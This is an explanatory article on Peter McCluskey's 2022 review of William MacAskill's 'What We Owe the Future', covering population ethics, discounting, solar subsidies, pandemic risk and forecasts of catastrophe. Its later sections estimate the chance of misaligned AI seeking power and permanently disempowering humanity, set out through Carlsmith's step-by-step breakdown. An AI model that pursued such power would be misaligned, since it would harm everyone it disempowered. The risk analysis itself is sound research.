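# Peter McCluskey's review of William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future

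## The book, the reviewer and what they agree on

Peter McCluskey reviewed *What We Owe the Future* on his blog, Bayesian Investor, on 23 September 2022. In the book, published the month before, the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be one of the main moral priorities for people alive today. McCluskey called it a mostly good book, caught somewhere between an activist movement and a small niche of philosophy. He found its conclusions more solid than he had expected. He disagreed modestly with the reasoning at many points, but he thought MacAskill had stated his claims cautiously enough for them to be convincing even where the arguments are questionable. He had larger doubts about messages that MacAskill implies but doesn't state clearly enough to argue with. He was also a little disappointed at how little the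 advice changed what he ought to do.

McCluskey writes long book reviews on the blog. In 2020 he reviewed *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. He has also made forecasts about such threats as a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### The case for longtermism

MacAskill is a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. He rests longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and people alive now can make their lives go better. Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, retells MacAskill's example supporting the first premise. A hiker drops glass on a trail, knowing that a child may cut herself on it. The hiker's reason for picking up the pieces seems the same whether the child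 comes along next week or in a century, and MacAskill concludes that distance in time is like distance in space.

The second premise rests on arithmetic. Kieran Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, supposes that humanity lasts another million years, about the lifespan of a typical mammalian species, at a tenth of its present population. About 8 trillion people would then be yet to live, a thousand for each person alive now. For the third premise, MacAskill offers a way to measure influence. The long-term value of bringing something about is the product of its significance (how much better it makes things on average while it lasts), persistence (how long it lasts) and contingency (how much it depended on particular people or events, rather than being something that would have happened anyway). The value is close to zero if any of these three factors is close to zero.

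MacAskill describes two ways to improve the future. One is to safeguard civilization's survival. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, in Astral Codex Ten, explains a comparison that MacAskill borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a world of 10 billion people, one nuclear war kills 9 billion and a slightly larger one kills everybody. The larger war kills only a billion more people, but Parfit held that going from the first war to the second is a greater loss than going from peace to the first, because it also removes everyone who would have lived afterwards. The other way is trajectory change, MacAskill's term for a lasting change in how good civilization is while it survives, rather than in how long it survives.

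Plant objects that the conclusion does not follow from the three premises. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. He is right that the argument as stated does not compare helping future people with other causes. The best repair is to appeal to the size of the future population, since few groups that anyone might help outnumber the living by a thousand to one. The argument then depends more heavily on the third premise, that we can improve future people's lives, because a huge population adds nothing to the case if present people cannot predictably affect it.

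In the rest of the book, MacAskill describes episodes in which people changed the course of history, above all the abolition of slavery, and warns of value lock-in, an event that makes one system of values persist for an extremely long time. Three chapters cover extinction, civilizational collapse (the loss of industrial civilization, from which survivors might not recover) and long technological stagnation. He then asks whether it is good for happy people to come into existence and whether the future will be good on balance, and closes with advice on causes, donations and careers.

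### How much distant people count

MacAskill's first premise is that future people matter significantly. He does not claim that their interests deserve the same weight as those of present people in every case. McCluskey approves of this restraint. He writes that by not endorsing utilitarianism's requirement that everyone count equally, MacAskill avoids several conclusions that make utilitarianism unpopular. MacAskill can stay unsure how much to care about animals and can skip the hard arguments about the morally correct discount rate.

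McCluskey's biggest disagreement with Ord was about equal weight. In his 2020 *Book review* of *The Precipice*, he objected to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting everyone equally whenever they live. He would not value people living billions of years from now exactly as much as people living today, and he was troubled by what valuing them equally implies. On Setiya's figures, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8 million lives in expectation, so a strict utilitarian should prefer it to saving a million people today. McCluskey argued that having only a tiny chance of affecting the distant future would hardly release a utilitarian from devoting most of their life to the people who will live then, even if that chance were as small as that of being hit by a meteorite while a tornado carries you off, on the day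 you win the lottery.

He had once thought that a discount rate, which shrinks the value of wellbeing by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, could settle the matter. At one percent a year, a death a thousand years from now counts for less than one twenty-thousandth of a death today, so the distant future has almost no weight. Ord persuaded him that this was not quite the right way to resolve the tension. Economists have a good reason to discount money, since an extra dollar does less for people who are richer, but that reason does not apply to wellbeing itself, and Ord considers it arbitrary to prefer wellbeing merely because it comes earlier.

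The Oxford philosopher John Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shows how strange such a preference is by applying it to the past. If later wellbeing counts for less, the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars was far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. At a discount rate of one percent a year, a single death in Caesar's Gaul would outweigh some 400 million deaths in the 1940s. Discounting only from the present forwards avoids this, but the value of an event then depends on when someone judges it, and a person may do exactly what she ought to do today while knowing that she will later have reason to undo it.

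McCluskey also tried to resolve the problem by suggesting that an additional life might have value in proportion to how much uniqueness it brings to the world, so that one more person matters less among 10^100 people than among today's few billion. He could not convince himself that this was enough. His main answer drew on dealism, which treats moral questions as questions about what agreements people could reach. He wrote that he was not willing to be a pure altruist and that he valued his own life above that of a person in a distant galaxy. He thought agreements and cultures can move people towards valuing one another more equally, and he counted this as part of how societies become civilized, but he expected that demanding full equality now would mostly produce pretence.

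This places him closer to MacAskill than to Ord, and a longtermist can hold such a position. Floris (2026) argues from a theory of rights that distant future people have moral status, though less than present people. That is incompatible with strong longtermism, which holds that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today, but consistent with a moderate version.

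McCluskey's praise for MacAskill's restraint fits the opening chapter better than the later one on population. Plant reports that in the later chapter MacAskill defends something very close to the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. Because MacAskill is uncertain about moral theory, he adopts a low "critical level", a threshold of wellbeing above which an added life makes the world better. Plant notes that a threshold this low gives practically the same results as the total view.

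### The migraine argument

The population chapter also changed McCluskey's mind. In it, MacAskill argues against the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized this view in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If neutrality is right, extinction is bad for those it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss, so the case for safeguarding survival is weaker. Trajectory change would remain important, because some people will presumably exist in any case and their lives can go better or worse.

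McCluskey had already leaned towards treating additional lives as good, but he could not point to anything clearly wrong with neutrality. MacAskill's thought experiment supplied it. A woman with a mild vitamin deficiency is considering having a child. If she conceives now, the child will have a mostly good life with occasional migraines. If she waits a few months, she will have a different child, whose life differs in no important way except that it is free of migraines. The argument then runs:

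1. By neutrality, having no child and having the child with migraines are equally good.
2. By neutrality again, having no child and having the migraine-free child are equally good.
3. Equality is transitive: if two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another. So the child with migraines and the migraine-free child are equally good outcomes.
4. But it is plainly better to wait and have the child without migraines.

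Step 4 contradicts step 3, so an assumption must be dropped, and MacAskill drops neutrality. McCluskey found this a strong argument that his own approval of additional lives should be more than a personal preference, but he was unsure how much more.

Someone who thinks an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody might reject step 4, because the two children are different people and waiting is not better for either of them. Broome had already published a version in 2005 that avoids this objection. He compares a world without a certain person to two worlds that contain her, and she is better off in one of those two than in the other. Both contain exactly the same people, and the difference is good for her and bad for nobody, so it is very hard to deny that the world where she is better off is the better one.

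### Neither better nor worse

The weak point is in the first two steps. Neutrality means that adding a person is neither better nor worse, but these steps require it to be "equally good". Broome himself points out that one option can be neither better nor worse than another without being equally good. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between staying in France with a mother who needs him and leaving to join the Free French. Plausibly neither choice is better, but they are not equal either, because they realize values too different to weigh precisely against each other. Philosophers call such options incommensurate. Setiya makes the same reply to MacAskill. He notes that being a philosopher may be neither better nor worse than being a poet, but it does not follow that being a philosopher is equally good whatever the pay.

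Incommensurateness is not transitive, so step 3 fails. One can say without contradiction that having either child is neither better nor worse than having no child, and that having the migraine-free child is better than having the child with migraines. The migraine argument, as McCluskey tells it, therefore refutes only the form of neutrality that treats the options as equal. His review does not discuss the form that treats them as incommensurate.

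Broome has a second argument against that other form. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, illustrates it with small numbers, each representing how well a person's whole life goes.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B is A with Cain added, so by neutrality B is not worse than A. C is better than B, since Cain gains more than Eve loses and everyone ends up equal, so C is not worse than A either. Yet C differs from A only in that Eve is worse off, which is bad, and Cain exists, which is supposed to be neutral. Together, a bad change and a neutral one should make C worse than A. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out the harm to Eve. Global warming will kill a great many people and also change how many people are ever born, so a greedy neutrality would probably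 make it neither good nor bad overall. Broome finds that absurd and gives up the intuition of neutrality, though he says he shares it.

Rabinowicz defends the intuition. He takes it to be only that adding a person does not by itself make the world better or worse, and he sees no reason why a change that is neutral in this sense should have no effect on the rest of the sum. He adds that Broome's own theory has a similar problem. Broome holds that there is a single level of wellbeing at which an added life makes no difference, but that the level is vague. Suppose two people at 30 and 40 fall to 3, while a hundred new people come into existence at 3. If the level is 1, the change is a large improvement (the total above the level goes from 68 to 204). If it is 3, the change is a disaster (the total goes from 64 to zero). Because the level is vague, Broome cannot say whether such a catastrophe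 is bad, either.

I think this leaves neutrality standing but expensive.

Defenders of the view must accept that creating people can cancel out serious harm to others, and those who reject it must say at what level of wellbeing a new life starts to count as a gain. McCluskey tentatively concludes that the value of additional lives is a bit more than a personal preference, which is about as much as the argument supports.

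Another reply concerns duty rather than value. Pete Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, complains that MacAskill overlooks a conditional obligation: if you choose to have a child, you should conceive it so as to avoid the migraines. This obligation accounts for the judgement in step 4 without ranking either child against having none. Broome similarly allows that a couple may do nothing wrong by declining to have a child, even if having one would make the world better. McCluskey, however, said explicitly that his subject was the intrinsic value of additional lives, which a rule about what prospective parents owe does not settle.

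Alexander read the same chapter and objected to where its argument leads. The argument begins with 5 billion people at a happiness of 100, on a scale where zero means not caring whether one lives or dies. The first step adds 5 billion people at 80 without making anyone worse off. The second puts everyone at 95, which is above the average of 90. Each step looks like an improvement, but enough repetitions end with a trillion people at 0.01. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Alexander would rather reject the first step and hold that creating people with positive but below-average lives is neutral to slightly bad. McCluskey had less reason to object, because in his review of Ord he had already called the Repugnant Conclusion close to what we should aim for in the long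 run, needing only modest adjustments.

### What the conclusion decides

Broome expected that giving up neutrality would upset a great many practical judgements. A few extra people now means some extra people in every later generation, so the effects of road safety, taxes or global warming on population could outweigh all their other effects. McCluskey did not draw that conclusion. He pointed out that the thought experiment sets aside how a new person helps or harms people who already exist, which is what people care about in most real choices about population. The ideologically charged disputes are also about those effects, with scientific progress on one side and limited resources on the other. He thought MacAskill was struggling to draw attention to a question that excites only a modest number of philosophers. McCluskey allowed that the value of additional lives might someday play a part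 in deciding whether to colonize the galaxy, but his intuition was that other considerations would almost entirely determine that decision.

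## Whether longtermism changes what people should do

MacAskill ends the book with two successes that he credits to long-term thinking. One is AI safety, research on keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe. He has watched people with explicitly longtermist motives turn it from a fringe concern into a respectable field. The other is solar power, where farsighted Greens in Germany helped the industry grow until it could compete on price. He also calls decarbonization a "proof of concept for longtermism".

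Yet MacAskill writes that the health benefits of cleaner air would justify rapid decarbonization on their own. McCluskey saw a tension here and elsewhere in the book, because MacAskill gives near-term reasons for a good deed and then credits longtermism with it. The two remarks are consistent, since a policy can be worthwhile for living people and also help later generations. But someone who cared only about the living would choose the same policy, so the example can't show that longtermism changes a decision. To show that, MacAskill needs cases where people would have acted differently if they had not cared about the distant future.

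### AI safety

McCluskey agrees that longtermist reasoning and an interest in AI safety tend to go together, but he asks why. Longtermism might lead people to AI safety, as MacAskill believes. Or something else, such as a willingness to take strange arguments seriously, might lead people to both.

McCluskey looks at two people who did much to win respect for AI safety. The first is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did as much for longtermism. McCluskey doesn't quite see signs that longtermism motivates Bostrom's interest in AI. This is only an impression, and Bostrom's best-known idea, "existential risk", counts against it. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, in the New Republic, describes the concept as a way of judging events by how likely they are to secure or threaten humanity's continued existence. Anyone who judges events that way has a longtermist reason to worry about AI, even if it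 isn't what motivates them.

The second is the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky. McCluskey quotes a tweet in which Yudkowsky says that people who value life and think sanely know that the galaxies of the future are the real value at risk. Yudkowsky says everyone else has given up on life or is too easily distracted to act on the danger of AI killing everyone very soon. McCluskey takes him to mean that nobody needs longtermism to be persuaded to focus on AI. That is a fair reading of the argument, since a danger to everyone alive is reason enough to focus on AI. But Yudkowsky also says that people who lack the longer view fail to act, which gives longtermism, or the outlook behind it, a practical role.

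Kelsey Piper reports something similar in her *Asterisk* magazine review of the book, which is also titled *What We Owe The Future*. She says that many people who devote their lives to stopping a particular technology from killing everyone this century are often moved by concern for the trillions who might live later. If so, MacAskill is partly right about what motivated the field, even though others could reach the same conclusion without longtermism.

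Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, argues that people can care about existential risk without accepting longtermism. He cites a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. If those dates are right, AI that does not share human goals might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. Alexander thought this was a strong way to get people's attention, but effective altruists were instead opening with the claim that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. McCluskey quotes the heading of Alexander's argument, "In The Very Short Run, We're All Dead", and adds that longtermism could easily distract people from AI risk.

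Forecasts of when AI could become catastrophic have shortened since then. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, lectured in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems are in control, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that in an interview that month he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, if nothing slows development, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Someone who believes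 even a fraction of this has reason to make AI a priority without any concern for later generations.

MacAskill's claim, however, is about how the AI safety field grew. When Cotra estimated even odds of transformative AI within thirty years, the danger was a weaker reason to act for anyone who looked only a decade or two ahead. Longtermism may therefore have mattered more to the people who built the field than it does to the case for AI safety today.

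The worry about distraction is harder to assess. Alexander expects a listener who hears about the year 30,000 to object that nobody can foresee effects so far away, when the important question is whether we are likely to die soon. MacAskill replied in a comment under the post, citing message testing by Rethink, a research group, which found that the educated public reacts about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk. When Rethink asked how much governments should prepare for about ten risks, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think that showed very much. The most popular messages were about pandemics, children and grandchildren, so they test concern for the next generation or two more than concern for the distant future. Another commenter replied that nobody can work on AI risk without accepting the arguments about AI, so persuading people of longtermism first only adds a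 step. The tests measured how much people liked a message, not what they did afterwards, so they can't show whether longtermism draws people towards work on AI or away from it.

### Where the two views recommend different things

Alexander also argued that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree in practice. To construct a disagreement, he imagined a choice between rescuing a billion people from poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores later generations, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. Alexander conceded that he had made up the certain rescue to make the numbers work, and that nobody is offered one in real life.

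His more realistic calculation starts from a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse. If only people alive today count, that chance is worth about 7,000 lives. Charities like those recommended by the evaluator GiveWell could save that many for about $30 million, so a short-termist should pay up to that much for it. On Setiya's figures, a longtermist who gives future people full weight should pay about a thousand times as much, or $30 billion. Both would fund a project that reduces the risk by this amount for less than $30 million, but only the longtermist would fund one that costs between $30 million and $30 billion. Alexander believed that $30 million could buy far more than a one-in-a-million reduction, and that both would therefore fund the projects people were actually considering.

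That claim depends on how many inexpensive ways to improve safety remain unfunded, and it becomes less true as donors pay for the best projects. In his comment, MacAskill doubted that the two groups agree about what is best even now, and he called any agreement fragile because it could change as more money flows into the work or the evidence shifts. He preferred to promote the goal itself rather than a convenient means to it. An animal welfare campaigner who urges people to give up meat for their health, for example, may find that they switch from beef to chicken, which does nothing for animal welfare.

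He gave three ways in which recruiting people through fear of extinction alone could go wrong:

- They may overlook dangers other than extinction, such as people using a well-controlled AI to lock in bad values. MacAskill thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way.
- They may conclude that AI could give them an immensely long and happy life, judge the risk small by comparison, and try to speed it up.
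- If AI progress slows, they may lose interest and move on to something unrelated to the long term.

The second scenario describes a serious disagreement, though events have gone against the third. Suppose that developing AI quickly carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, that a thirty-year delay would cut this to 1%, and that safe AI would greatly extend the lives of people who live to see it. Many people alive today would die during the delay, so someone who counts only the living could reasonably prefer to go fast. A longtermist would prefer to wait, because thirty years is a small part of the future and four percentage points of extinction risk is an enormous loss. Both care about AI safety but disagree about how much danger to accept. This is a better argument that longtermism matters in practice than the one McCluskey was answering, and his review does not discuss it.

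### Solar power

McCluskey found the evidence on solar power conflicting and said he felt confused. Solar panels became affordable through a learning curve, as manufacturers gained experience and cut costs. Under Swanson's law, the price usually falls about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. German demand must have raised production and so brought cheap panels closer. But McCluskey saw fairly steady progress before the Greens acted and only slightly faster growth in production after Germany passed its solar law. Demand elsewhere also seemed sufficient for progress to continue, and solar manufacturers were borrowing technology from the semiconductor industry. He concluded that Germany's "mix of longtermism and virtue signaling" had brought adoption forward by a year or two, which he counted as a modest benefit from longtermism.

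A learning curve can convert a lead in years into a difference in price. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 20%, then growth by a factor *g* multiplies the price by *g*^(−0.32). If production grows 40% a year, an industry that is one year ahead has made 1.4 times as many panels by any given date, and its panels are about 10% cheaper (1.4^(−0.32) ≈ 0.90). With a two-year lead, it has made 1.96 times as many, almost double, and its panels are about 20% cheaper. A lead of a year or two matters more than it sounds, because every buyer in the world gets the discount for as long as the lead lasts.

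The curve is weaker evidence about what would have happened without Germany. Swanson's law relates price to cumulative production, so steady progress along it shows how much the price falls with each doubling, but not how soon the next doubling would have come. McCluskey's remark about production volumes is more relevant. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) also notes that learning curves can't separate the cost reductions caused by extra production from those that would have happened anyway. It reports that panel prices fell 75% from 2010 to 2015. On the curve, five years of 40% growth would lower prices by only about 42%, so other factors, such as cheaper silicon and Chinese subsidies to manufacturers, probably caused much of the fall.

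Gerarden, an economist at Cornell, instead modelled competition among 15 firms that together made about 70% of conventional panels, selling to Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world between 2010 and 2015. He used sales data to estimate how strongly buyers responded to prices and subsidies. He then inferred what it cost each firm to make a panel, and how much a firm would invest in more efficient panels when it expected larger sales. With these estimates, he could rerun the model without the subsidies.

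If no country had subsidized buyers and firms had innovated just as much, people would have installed 51% less solar capacity over those years. The figure rises to 78% when the model accounts for firms innovating less in a smaller market. The German subsidies led firms to innovate more, and 86% of the additional solar capacity that resulted from this innovation was outside Germany.

These results support McCluskey's conclusion better than his reasons for it. He expected demand from other sources to keep the industry advancing without Germany, but most demand in this period depended on government subsidies. He also remarked that the panels would have replaced more fossil fuel near the equator. That is true of the panels Germany installed, but he ignores that German demand also made panels cheaper for buyers in sunnier countries.

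Gerarden measures the effect in installed capacity, but a rough conversion to years is possible. A market growing 40% a year takes about four and a half years to grow from 22% of a given size to the whole of it. By that conversion, all the world's subsidies to buyers advanced the market by four to five years, so McCluskey's estimate of one or two years for Germany alone looks reasonable. The comparison is loose because the model starts in 2010, after Germany's early years of subsidy, when its share of the world market was larger, so his estimate could easily be too low.

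Germany could also have spent less to gain its lead. It paid owners a fixed price over many years for the electricity their panels produced. *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (von Ditfurth and Rausch, 2025) modelled when homeowners and landlords decide to install panels, and found that they give little weight to income that arrives years later. *Solar Installations in Private Homes* (Rausch and von Ditfurth, 2025) reports that subsidizing the purchase would have saved over a third of the money. The same budget could then have paid for at least 50% more panels. The finding concerns costs within Germany, so it does not alter the estimate of a year or two, but it suggests that a farsighted policy worked less well because it relied on investors to value distant income.

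It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to longtermism. Solar panels installed in the 2000s lowered prices and emissions within a decade or two, so a voter who cared about her own children had reason enough to support them.

### Pandemics

Nearly half of MacAskill's chapter on extinction is about engineered pandemics. He cites expert opinion that they have a 1% chance of driving humanity extinct by 2100, which McCluskey thinks is too high. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization he co-founded, MacAskill described two projects that longtermists support. One is a lamp that emits far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet light that might sterilize a room's air and surfaces. The other is routine screening of wastewater around the world for unfamiliar viruses and bacteria.

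McCluskey regards preventing pandemics as a relatively cheap way to save lives within a few decades, so the case for it doesn't depend on the distant future. He grants that longtermism calls for more spending on such things than concern for the next 20 years alone would, but he thinks this difference is small compared with how far both are from current plans.

The 1% figure can support a strong short-term case. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, about a quarter of one percent falls in the first 20 years. Among 8 billion people, that is roughly 20 million expected deaths, or 2 million if the true risk is a tenth as large. At the price per life implied by Alexander's calculation, a little over $4,000, a programme that halved the 1% risk would be worth more than $40 billion even to people who care only about the next 20 years.

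This count of expected deaths omits pandemics that kill millions without killing everyone; including them would strengthen the short-term case. It also omits everyone who would have lived later, who are the longtermist's main concern. The risk may grow as biotechnology improves, in which case less than a quarter of it falls in the first 20 years. The count also doesn't show how much of the risk any programme could remove.

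MacAskill accepts most of McCluskey's point. In his comment to Alexander, he wrote that a sane world would be doing far better on catastrophic risk "even if everyone only cared about the next 20 years". He reasons similarly about strong and weak longtermism. In the interview, he guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding the future. He would be very happy with 1%, so he sees no practical difference for now between an ideal of 1%, 10% or more.

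The argument works for the first steps, especially for measures like far-UVC lamps, which would also prevent ordinary respiratory infections. It fails for measures whose main benefit comes after a catastrophe. A sealed refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through the worst possible pandemic would save almost nobody if only the next 20 years counted. But for someone who agrees with Parfit about extinction, it might be one of the best uses of money.

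### How little the advice changes

Like McCluskey, the reviewer Alexander was disappointed by the book's advice, in his case the suggestions for improving society's values. As a suggestion of his own, he proposed campaigning against factory farming of octopuses now, while few businesses depend on it.

MacAskill's intended audience partly explains this. When the book came out, a reader told him that he largely hadn't said which of its recommendations matter most. MacAskill agreed that this made the book less useful to effective altruists. He had written most of the middle chapters to show someone who thinks it's crazy to suppose we can improve the long-term future at all that there are many ways to do it. Ranking them would have taken several more books, including one just on the size of the risk from AI, and the rankings might have gone out of date within years. A version for effective altruists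 would have had far more about priorities, numbers and AI. McCluskey had already reviewed Ord's book on many of the same dangers, so he was very unlike the reader MacAskill was trying to persuade.

That defence is reasonable for the chapters on what is possible. It is less reasonable for the last chapter, where MacAskill gives advice on careers and donations, because someone choosing a career has to know which problem to work on first.

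Piper makes this complaint more forcefully than McCluskey. She finds the advice "disappointingly scant": vote, be a "moral weirdo", pursue a career in effective altruism. She writes that most effective altruists would readily name preventing extinction as the most important longtermist work and can point to concrete tasks, such as designing better protective equipment. Unlike McCluskey, she shares MacAskill's worldview almost entirely and wants longtermists to be more specific about what follows from it.

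Piper traces the gap to a disagreement about AI. MacAskill thinks people will probably be able to give AI systems the goals they choose, and in a footnote he puts the chance of losing control to them this century at around 3%. On that view, it is urgent to improve human values before AI systems entrench them. Piper expects people to fail at setting those goals, in which case better human values would be of little use and technical safety work would be the priority. The disagreement is about how AI is likely to go wrong, so caring more about the future wouldn't settle it.

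## How likely AI takeover, extinction and collapse are

In his Bayesian Investor review, McCluskey judges the size of only one catastrophic risk, extinction by engineered pandemic. He thinks the book's 1% estimate is too high because people who want to do harm have easier and more reliable ways to do it, but he doesn't give his own figure. He also gives no probability for AI takeover, though he doesn't consider takeover by a single AI the default outcome. He doesn't discuss the book's chapters on collapse and stagnation.

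Others challenged MacAskill's numbers more directly. McCluskey also forecast many of the same risks that summer and autumn, in a tournament whose results are relevant to both men's views.

### AI takeover

In an endnote, MacAskill estimates a 3% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, will take over this century. He also describes about four paths the world economy could take, giving a 35% chance to stagnation, in which growth slows, and 30% to faster-than-exponential growth.

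Eli Lifland, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, reviewed the book on 1 September 2022, three weeks before McCluskey. He put the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at 35%, and was 90% confident that MacAskill's 3% was too low. He used a breakdown by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

1. By 2100 people can afford to build AI that beats humans at the tasks that matter for gaining power, makes plans, and understands the world well enough to overpower us (80%).
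2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy it (85%).
3. Building AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that does but looks attractive to deploy (75%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage (90%).
5. They permanently disempower all of humanity (80%).
6. This destroys most of the value the future could have had (95%).

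The product is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 35%. Lifland was pessimistic mainly because controlling an agent much more capable than its controllers seems very hard, and he saw little hope in existing methods. He also thought few systems would be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to go further. He was not very sure of the total and could imagine ending up anywhere between 10% and 90%. Carlsmith first estimated a 5% chance of takeover by 2070 and had raised it above 10% by May 2022. The Samotsvety forecasters' combined estimate was 25% by 2100.

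This calculation multiplies the probabilities of its steps, so small disagreements about each step can make a large difference to the result. Six steps at 84% each give Lifland's answer, while six steps at 56% each give MacAskill's answer of 3%, even though each step is more likely than not.

Lifland and MacAskill disagree partly about when powerful AI will arrive. Lifland infers from the endnote that MacAskill gives about a 33% chance of transformative AI this century, adding the 3% for takeover to the 30% for explosive growth, while Lifland himself gives 80%. If Lifland used 33% for his first step and kept the other five, his takeover estimate would fall from 35% to about 14%, still almost five times MacAskill's. So they disagree more about what happens after such AI exists. MacAskill's numbers imply about a 9% chance that it takes over, and Lifland's imply about 44%. AI progress since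 2022 has made 33% look far too low, but it is weaker evidence about the later steps.

MacAskill also objects to treating takeover as a kind of extinction. Humans might survive it, and even if they didn't, the AI systems would continue a civilization of their own, which could be good or bad. He therefore classes takeover partly as trajectory change, because it affects which civilization continues. Lifland accepted that this was technically true but doubted that it mattered much. He was 90% confident that over nine in ten misaligned takeovers would kill everyone or be practically as bad.

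MacAskill has since argued that humanity would probably survive being disempowered by AI. He puts its chance of lasting past 2100 at better than even, and perhaps 80% or more. Keeping some people alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so it would happen if even a few AIs cared slightly about doing it, whether out of nostalgia, to keep a promise or to run experiments. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of all living people, but puts the chance of full extinction at only around 25%. These estimates don't refute Lifland, because he was counting lost potential as well as deaths, and people kept alive for an AI's experiments would also have lost their future.

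MacAskill's estimate of the risk may have risen a little. Around 2020 he put the total existential risk this century, from all causes, at 1%. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a later statement in which he puts the risk from AI alone at 1–10%, depending on how existential risk is defined. The book in that title, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. MacAskill calls himself more optimistic than several leading AI safety researchers, but he doesn't think he disagrees with them deeply.

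### Stagnation and collapse

MacAskill considers stagnation the most likely of the economic paths he discusses because new ideas are getting harder to find. Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, whereas the Large Hadron Collider took thousands of people and about $5 billion. Research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, but productivity grows no faster than it did then. A given amount of research now produces at most a five-hundredth as much growth, so progress will slow if research effort stops multiplying.

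A long stagnation is dangerous because it could leave humanity stuck with technologies that can destroy it, without good defences against them. MacAskill thinks it could last a very long time. Even if it were 90% likely to last only two centuries and 10% likely to last ten thousand years, its expected length would be almost 1,200 years (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000).

Lifland put the chance of stagnation at 5%, as did a group of five Samotsvety forecasters that included him. He thought transformative AI 80% likely, so his 5% is a quarter of the probability he left for futures without it. MacAskill's figures imply a share of about half. Lifland expected some countries to turn to genetic enhancement or human cloning if growth looked likely to stall, and he thought economic statistics missed much of what the internet had contributed. His prediction about enhancement and cloning is speculative, but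 his point about AI is strong, because MacAskill's argument assumes that more research needs more researchers, and AI that does research removes that limit.

MacAskill is more hopeful about collapse. He considers nuclear winter, extreme climate change and the depletion of fossil fuels, and concludes that civilization is very resilient and survivors would probably rebuild it. His evidence includes the rebuilding of Hiroshima after the atomic bomb and Europe's recovery from the Black Death. If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, about 80 million would remain, far more than were alive when farming began. They would also have crops, tools and books that the first farmers lacked.

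MacAskill's examples are better evidence that people can recover from a disaster than that they can restart industry. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and medieval Europe had not yet industrialized. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, with coal that was easy to reach. Survivors would know that industry is possible, which the first industrialists did not, but they might lack cheap fuel. MacAskill includes fossil fuel depletion on his list for this reason.

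### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, so McCluskey was taking part when he published his review. Its 169 participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. McCluskey was one of 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The other 80 were experts, some on particular dangers such as AI or pandemics and some on existential risk in general.

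Nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, so the organizers used real outcomes to score only the questions that would resolve by 2030. For most of the more distant questions, they scored participants on how close their forecasts came to the median forecast of others they had not talked to. McCluskey saw that this rewarded groupthink and might discourage people from using evidence that is hard to explain. But he thought the incentives were weak enough that people might have aimed for accuracy anyway.

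*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the overall results, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the results for pathogens. In the table, "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
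|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

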